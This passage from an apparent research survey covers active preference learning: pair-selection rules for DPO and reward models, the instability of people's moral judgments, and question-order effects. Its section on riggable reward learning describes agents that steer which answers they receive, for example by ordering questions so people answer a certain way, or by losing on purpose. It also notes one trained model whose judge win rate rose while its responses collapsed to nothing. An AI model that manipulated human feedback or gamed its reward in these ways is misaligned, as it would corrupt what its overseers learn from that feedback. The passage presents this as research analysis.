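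Their two new rules favour pairs with a large difference in quality. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the largest gap that the predicted ranges allow. Suppose the predicted rewards are 2 ± 0.5 for response A, 1 ± 2 for B and −1 ± 0.5 for C. B could beat C by as much as 3 − (−1.5) = 4.5, more than the largest gap for any other pair, so DeltaUCB picks B and C. *InfoMax*, a rule based only on uncertainty, picks A and B instead, because the ranges allow A's chance of beating B to be anything from 18% to 97%. The other new rule, *DRTS*, draws random rewards from the ensemble's posterior and pairs a response that scores best in one draw with a response that scores worst in another.

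Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset of about 60,000 pairs from the same prompts. On each dataset, they trained a language model with 8 billion parameters using DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gain over the untrained starting point, on scales from 0 to 1. The language-model column shows the average across four benchmarks covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general quality.

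| Selection rule | Pair it selects | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely winners | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest possible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst after scoring all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
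| DeltaQwen | Always the same large and small model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better language model than 60,000 random pairs did. This is the basis for the claim of equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match a full dataset chosen without active selection. Random pairs also did well for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues take as a sign that variety matters more than large gaps in training them.

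The language-model gains have little to do with uncertainty. InfoMax, the rule closest to the methods in earlier sections, did worse than random selection. DeltaQwen, which uses neither uncertainty estimates nor a judge, did best. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's is better. A learner learns almost nothing about people's preferences from an answer it can already predict, but the pair is still useful for DPO because it clearly contrasts a good response with a bad one. Much of the gains therefore seems to come from choosing good training examples rather than asking informative questions.

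Over half of DRTS's advantage over random selection comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge the quality of responses. Its advantage was 0.03 on mathematics and 0.02 on following instructions.

Double Thompson sampling did badly because it is designed to find the best response, so it tends to compare two strong ones. Finding the best response can be the right goal in other settings. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) pair a likely winner with either a strong rival or the rival whose chance of winning is most uncertain. On a numerical test function with two inputs, an equal mix of these two approaches needed the fewest comparisons to find the best point.

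### Random pairs from the model itself

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection while the language model was still changing. In this *online* version of DPO, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares some of them, and the model updates before writing more. The trained models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5, so again no people made the comparisons.

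The active learner first kept the prompts on which the model's responses had the highest entropy, then selected the pairs of responses with the largest *implicit margin*, which is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. In DPO, a response's implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training. The baseline picked pairs at random with the same labelling budget.

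Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. They tested 27 combinations of task, judge and model, three times each. Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of them, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. On general instructions with the full GPT-5 as judge, the 7-billion-parameter model won 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on actively selected ones, which is no better than the starting model. Active selection also took 20 times as long per round, 181 seconds instead of 9.

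Win rates can be a poor guide to quality when a model judges the responses. In one run, the model being trained gave steadily shorter responses until all 16 in a sample were empty, while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Active selection sometimes seemed to prevent such collapses. When the smallest Gemma model was trained for harmlessness using a safety-focused judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average if the pairs were random, but held steady if they were actively selected.

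The averages don't show a general protective effect, though. On the instruction-following task, a Llama model with a weak judge lost 9.4 points with chosen pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. With only three runs per combination, one collapsed run can account for differences of this size.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that choosing comparisons by uncertainty didn't reliably beat random selection when training a language model. Both methods favoured large gaps, but these helped only in the first study. Several differences in design could explain this disagreement.

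| | ActiveUltraFeedback | Random Is Hard to Beat |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner selects | Two responses for every prompt | Prompts, then pairs of responses |
| Who writes the responses | 30 other models | The model being trained |
| Timing | Dataset finished before training (offline) | Responses collected during training (online) |
| How it predicts the gap | Separate reward ensemble | The trained model's implicit rewards |
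| Who answers | A large language model | Reward models and GPT-5 |
| Random baseline | Two of the 30 responses | Pairs from the current model |
| Size of the trained model | 8 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |

The most likely explanation is the source of the responses. Thirty models of very different sizes write responses of very different quality, while several attempts by one model tend to be similar. Suppose the rewards of the 30 responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Two random responses then differ by 2.3 on average, and the best and worst differ by 8.2. If one model writes four responses whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, a random pair differs by 0.3 on average, and the best and worst by 0.6. Even a perfect selection rule could find only near-ties among those four. Oh and colleagues suggest a related reason, that responses from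 the current model are already so relevant to its training that it is hard to improve on random pairs.

How each method predicts the gap may also matter. Implicit rewards all equal zero at the start of online training, so they can't rank the first pairs. Later, a large implicit margin means the model already strongly favours one response. DPO's training signal for a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and $m$ is the margin by which the model favours the preferred response. If the judge agrees with the model and $m = 3$, the signal is 5% of its maximum, compared with 50% at a margin of zero. The chosen pairs therefore change the model little unless the judge disagrees with it. In the offline study, a separate ensemble predicted the gap, so the language model may not yet have learned the difference between the two responses.

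Prompt selection is another possible cause. The active learner in the online study left out prompts where the model's responses had low entropy, so its training set was a skewed sample of tasks, while the offline study used every prompt. Model size probably explains less, because the largest models in the two studies are close in size. The type of judge is also unlikely to be the cause, since both studies used models as judges and the online result held across several of them.

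No experiment has separated these causes. Applying DeltaUCB to responses from the model being trained would show whether large gaps help online, and applying the implicit-margin rule to the 30-model pool would test the selection rule itself.

### Getting the order of every pair right

Near-ties can still be worth asking about if the goal is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, score a pair by the uncertainty in its estimated gap minus the size of that gap:

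$$D(a,b) - |\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)|,$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $D$ is half the width of the confidence interval for the gap. The score is positive only if the interval includes zero, meaning that the learner can't yet tell which option is better. A pair with an estimated gap of 2 ± 1.5 scores −0.5, and one with a gap of 0.2 ± 0.6 scores 0.4. Rules that simply ask about the widest interval would choose the first pair, although its order is already clear.

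Zhao and Jun show how many answers this can save when each pair has its own unknown gap, so an answer about one pair gives no information about another. In their example, one gap is a small number $\epsilon$ and the rest are 1. With $d$ pairs, the widest-interval rule needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ answers because it spreads its queries almost evenly. The new rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ because it drops each easy pair once its order is clear. For 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 answers versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

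The saving depends on the learner needing the correct order of every pair, however small the difference. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the new rule needs about 10,100 answers, and 99% of them concern the one near-tie. A learner that only needs high rewards could guess the order of that pair and lose at most 0.01. The theory also assumes that no two options are exactly tied and that the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

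In Zhao and Jun's main experiment, the learner chose from comparisons that people had already answered, in a public dataset that Anthropic, an AI company, collected to make a chatbot helpful and harmless. The learner requested 50 labels at a time and fitted a linear reward function to features from a frozen language model with 2 billion parameters. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted held-out human choices more accurately with the new selection rule than with random selection or any of four other active methods. One of those, uncertainty sampling, started slowly but eventually almost caught up.

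They also used the fitted reward functions to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the choices, and both gave the new rule higher scores than all five alternatives, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

Uncertainty sampling did much worse on an artificial problem with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. In every hard pair, the two items differed along nearly the same combination of features, so a learner that kept asking about those pairs learned little about the rest. Including the confidence width in the score avoids this, because the width shrinks for a whole group of similar pairs as the answers come in.

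The stored dataset has one fixed answer per pair, so the experiment can't show what happens when a learner queries the same near-tie repeatedly or sends it to different people. The Bradley–Terry model treats each new answer as an independent draw with the same probability, and a learner that concentrates on near-ties relies heavily on that assumption.

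## When the answers are people's moral judgments

Some researchers want automated systems to follow people's moral judgments, for example about who should receive a scarce kidney or whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash. They usually ask people to compare two cases, then fit a Bradley–Terry model or something similar to the answers. An active learner will mostly select close calls for these comparisons, so it matters whether people answer a hard moral question the same way twice.

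### The same patients, again and again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, each profile listed the years of life the patient would gain, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and level of obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features rearranged so that people were less likely to recognise them.

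On the three easy pairs, the 52 participants in the analysis made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs, they departed from it 12–14% of the time on average. In the smaller study, which had 19 participants, the rate was 10% on the one comparably divisive pair. The abstract gives a wider range of 10–18%. These figures count departures from a person's usual choice, so they understate how often a second answer differs from the first. For the least stable pair, the average and spread across participants imply that the same person would give two different answers about 20% of the time.

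Haste doesn't seem to explain this. Slower answers weren't more stable overall, and on the hard pairs people took longer over the answers that differed from their usual choice. Stability was lower when a person's fitted scores for the two patients were close, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that these close cases are also the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. A learner that selects them will therefore collect the answers that people are least likely to repeat.

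Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. For a simulated judge who followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on 89%. The researchers take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they decided. However, the simulated judge never gave a noisy answer, so noisy answers from people with fixed priorities could explain part of the gap.

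### Simulated people who break the assumptions

Noise in people's answers and changes in their priorities affect an active learner differently. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated both, as well as people whose reasoning doesn't fit the learner's model.

Most of their simulated people scored each case by a weighted sum of its features, with random weights between −1 and 1, and chose the higher-scoring case in each pair. Each case had 3 to 15 features. The learner asked 5 to 50 questions, fitted a linear support vector machine to the answers, and predicted the person's choices on 1,000 other pairs. It chose its questions at random, by closeness to the fitted boundary (Tong and Koller's rule), or by BALD. Each result is an average over 50 simulated people. When preferences were stable, linear and free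 of noise, both active methods beat random questions in every setting.

| Broken assumption | Where active selection still won | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The person's weights change partway through | With 5 features, BALD overtook random questions within 10 to 20 questions of some changes | With 10 features and a late change, both active methods were often no better than random questions, or worse |
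| The person follows a decision tree | BALD had a marginal lead after 30 questions when there were many features | With few features, both active methods were level or worse |
| The weight of one feature depends on another | Both methods led if there were few such interactions | The lead disappeared as interactions multiplied |
| The person uses features the learner can't see | Both methods led if few features were missing | The lead shrank as more were missing |
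| Each choice includes a random error | BALD led even with a lot of noise | The boundary rule fell to the level of random questions when noise was high |
| The weights vary from one question to the next | Active selection led only if the variation was small | Both methods were level with random questions in most settings |

The simulated people's preferences changed after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some people narrowed their attention to one feature, some widened it from one feature to all of them, and some switched to unrelated weights, which was the hardest change to recover from. When people only narrowed their attention to their four most important features, both active methods recovered well and did better than random questions.

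A late change in a person's weights probably hurts an active learner because its old answers are about near-ties. Suppose the new weights point 45 degrees away from the old ones, and the differences between cases are spread evenly in all directions. The change then reverses the answers for a quarter of random pairs, but for about half of the pairs that were nearly tied under the old weights. Out of 30 old answers, about 8 would now be wrong if the learner had asked about random pairs, and about 15 if it had asked only about near-ties.

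Keswani and colleagues suggest dropping early answers or giving recent ones more weight. But this throws away good data if the person's preferences haven't changed, and most of the remedies they discuss require the designer to know in advance what will go wrong.

With the wrong type of model, active selection lost most of its advantage but was not much worse than random selection. The harm was greater in the earlier example of a line fitted to a curve, where chosen queries led to six times the minimum error. With at most 50 questions, the error from having few answers may still be large enough to hide the bias.

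The two kinds of noise differ in size at the same value of $\sigma$. In the first, a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the difference between the two scores. In the second, the person draws new weights for every question, each with variance $\sigma^2/d$ for $d$ features. If feature values are spread evenly from 1 to 10, the second kind typically changes the difference in scores by about $4\sigma$, four times as much as the first, which may explain part of the contrast in the table. Varying weights also cause more noise on pairs that differ more, so a learner can't avoid the noise by asking about very different patients.

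### A larger study of kidney decisions

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the kidney experiment with eight features and up to five sessions. They analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On the six repeated pairs, participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other.

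This study has better evidence that priorities shift. Models fitted to a person's answers from different sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which independent noise alone wouldn't cause. But the correlation was only −0.12, and the study covered at most two weeks.

The instability also affected predictions. A personal neural network based on the Bradley–Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the 147 people for whom both were stable. For the unstable group, a model trained on one session also tended to become less accurate over later questions, significantly so in three of four tests.

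The more stable participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, much like the simulated people who narrowed their attention. They may have been tired, in which case a system should trust their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should trust the later ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone can't show which happened, and recommends collecting people's reasons too.

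Both kidney studies used random questions, apart from the repeated pairs and attention checks, so they don't show how people respond to a learner that keeps asking about close calls. Researchers already use active learning on moral questions, for example in a 2023 survey by Johnston and colleagues about allocating healthcare resources. Keswani and colleagues call for human studies that compare questions the learner chooses with random ones, and note that these studies would be slow and expensive.

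### When asking changes the answer

The argument that a Bayesian learner can ignore how it chose its questions depends on one question not affecting the answer to the next. That may not be true of survey questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, with the three topics in random order. Respondents' preference for government authority was stronger when a topic came second or third than when it came first. Their preference for international governance was stronger only when a topic came third, and their preference for safety as an objective didn't change significantly.

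Weighting can't correct for an effect like this. Suppose people would favour the patient who has waited longer in 60% of cases if each case were the first they saw, but in only 45% after twenty hard trade-offs. If a learner always starts with twenty hard trade-offs, LURE can restore the right mix of cases in the later answers. But all of those answers still come from people who have just faced the hard trade-offs, so as more people answer, the estimate approaches 45% rather than 60%.

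In principle, the learner could model the effect of earlier questions and answers by letting the probability of each answer depend on them, as in $p(y_t \mid x_t, D_{t-1}, \theta)$. The selection probabilities would still cancel. But to estimate the size of the effect, the learner needs answers to similar cases at different points in the sequence. An active learner tends to ask harder questions as it learns more, so it can easily confuse the effect of a question's position with that of its difficulty. Putting some questions in random positions helps to separate the two.

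The choice of questions can also change a result without changing any answer. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) examines voting advice applications, which match voters to parties through a questionnaire. Some questions have highly correlated answers, so their topics count more heavily in the recommendation, which favours the parties that do well on those topics. The paper also warns that a designer could exploit the order of questions, because early questions tend to get more weight and people often skip later ones.

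Comparisons also force people to choose when they may have no settled view. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives the example of a runaway trolley that will kill either a person's mother or a thousand strangers. Someone who wants both to protect family and to save as many people as possible may have no answer they would stand by. If they have to choose, they may answer arbitrarily, and the learner will treat that answer as a preference.

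One remedy is to let people report that they can't decide. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 50% chance that two options are tied, and a 25% chance for each option that it is better by 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a forced choice can't change the learner's probability of a tie, because each option is equally likely to be chosen whether or not there is a tie. If people report indecision whenever options are tied and never otherwise, a single answer reveals whether there is a tie. In simulations with BALD, Flanigan and Si found that such reports can considerably reduce the number of questions a learner needs, even when the reports don't separate conflict from indifference.

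Some moral views can't be learned from comparisons of two patients. A person might want each social group to receive kidneys in proportion to its share of the waiting list. Whether a particular patient should get a kidney then depends on who gets the others, which the comparison leaves out. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest views of this kind can't be identified from such comparisons, however the learner chooses the pairs. The learner would have to ask about the policy as a whole.

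### When a learner gains by steering

A learner can influence answers by accident, but some learners would also benefit from influencing them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. Such an agent can benefit from influencing the answers if its actions affect what it learns and it judges each plan by the reward function it would have at the end of that plan.

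In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. A child who wants to be a banker gets 10 points for succeeding, and a child who wants to be a doctor gets 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask means choosing the goal. The child will ask the mother even if doing so loses the child 1 point under either goal, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 point available from asking the father.

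Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it learns on average. They also define a stricter standard. Let $h$ be the history of the agent's actions and observations, and let $\mu$ be a possible environment, meaning a full description of how the world would respond to the agent. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is some fixed $P(R \mid \mu)$ such that

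$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

for every reward function $R$ and history $h$. The correct reward function then depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's actions can reveal those facts but not alter them. This holds in the example if the child knows that the parents agree but not what they will say.

A process can be unriggable but still open to influence. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, asking either one gives "banker" half the time. But when the parents would disagree, the choice of parent still determines the goal. Similarly, suppose a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent can arrange beforehand to be rewarded if the other side wins. It still has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win or a black win, but it will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

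An experiment tested the parent example on a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. It compared a standard agent with one whose correct goal was always whatever the mother would say. The rewards below use the mother's answer as the correct goal for both agents.

| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its reward | Reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
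| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then collects the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Avoids both and collects the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin flip | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent makes a trip to hear an answer it can already predict, because "banker" becomes the official goal only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids a question because it knows the answer. Until it asks, it gives each goal a probability of one half and so values the money at 5, whereas asking would leave it with a goal worth at most 1.

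The second agent uses the remedy that Armstrong and colleagues propose. The designer fixes a default behaviour in advance, here walking straight to the mother, and defines the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following it. The agent can still do other things, such as asking other people, but it can't change what it would have learned from the default. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write its own, but it gains nothing from doing so if its goal is the reward that person would have written had the agent never been switched on.

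This remedy requires the designer to specify a lot beforehand, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer may therefore have to give up some ability to correct the agent later to protect against steering.

BALD doesn't by itself create an incentive to steer people's answers, because it scores questions by information and doesn't reward one answer over another. The incentive appears when the agent also acts on what it learns and chooses questions to increase its final reward. Order effects give it a way to steer answers without lying. If people approve of an easy task more often when asked about it first, the agent can increase its reward by asking about it first. For moral questions, the default could be a fixed questionnaire in random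 order, with the agent trying to predict the answers. But the agent's earlier conversations could still change how people answer the actual questionnaire, so their answers would no longer show what they would have said without the agent.

### When to ask, and when to ask at random

A language-model assistant deciding whether to ask a clarifying question has to weigh the interruption against the risk of a wrong guess. If a wrong guess wastes an hour and a question takes a minute, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 60. An assistant that is 95% sure should ask, and one that is 99% sure should go ahead. But if it is right only 90% of the time when it is 99% sure, it loses an average of six minutes on each of these tasks and never asks the question that would expose the problem. The same feedback loop keeps an overconfident learner from discovering a group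 it has overlooked.

Random questions break the loop because they don't depend on the agent's confidence. If an agent is confidently wrong on 2% of cases, the chance that 100 random questions include at least one of these is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

If an agent is confidently wrong on 0.5% of cases, asking people about 100 random cases has a 39% chance of revealing at least one of these errors. Even if all 100 answers match the agent's predictions, its error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The agent can improve its chance of finding an error by drawing only from cases where it is confident. If those make up 80% of all cases, an overall rate of 2% confident errors becomes 2.5% among them, and the chance of finding one in 100 queries rises from 87% to 92%.

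An unexpected answer doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, because people are inconsistent too. Suppose they depart from their settled view 1% of the time, as on the easiest kidney pairs. Among 100 random questions, about two will reveal real errors by the agent and one will be a false alarm. Asking the surprising questions again on another day would usually separate the real errors from the false alarms. Repetition also helps with hard cases: if someone makes their usual choice 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers matches it 95% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions at different times when the stakes are high.

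The value of finding an error depends on how many other errors share its cause. Suppose the agent will decide 10,000 more cases and is confidently wrong on 200 of them. If all 200 have the same cause, and finding one leads to a fix for the rest, 100 random questions prevent about 173 errors on average. If the errors instead come from 20 unrelated causes of equal size, the same questions uncover about two causes and prevent about 19 errors. If the agent will decide only 100 more cases, it would make about two errors, and 100 questions are hard to justify.

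People answer these questions quickly. In the larger of the first two kidney studies, they took an average of 8.5 seconds over each repeated pair, so 100 similar questions would take about 14 minutes. Getting people to keep answering is harder. Only 29 of the 82 people recruited for that study answered all 600 questions, and in the 2025 study, 132 of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions. Both studies asked people to come back on several days, so these completion rates don't show how many questions people will tolerate in one sitting.

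There is less evidence about how fatigue affects the answers. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, found that choosing annotators partly by their mood and fatigue reduced labelling errors. But the study used simulated annotators and assumed that fatigue lowered their performance by 2% or 4%, so it can't show how quickly real people tire.

An agent shouldn't save its random questions for the end of a session. If people answer less carefully by then, the agent could mistake errors caused by their fatigue for its own. Mixing a few random questions into each session, at random positions, avoids this and spreads the burden.
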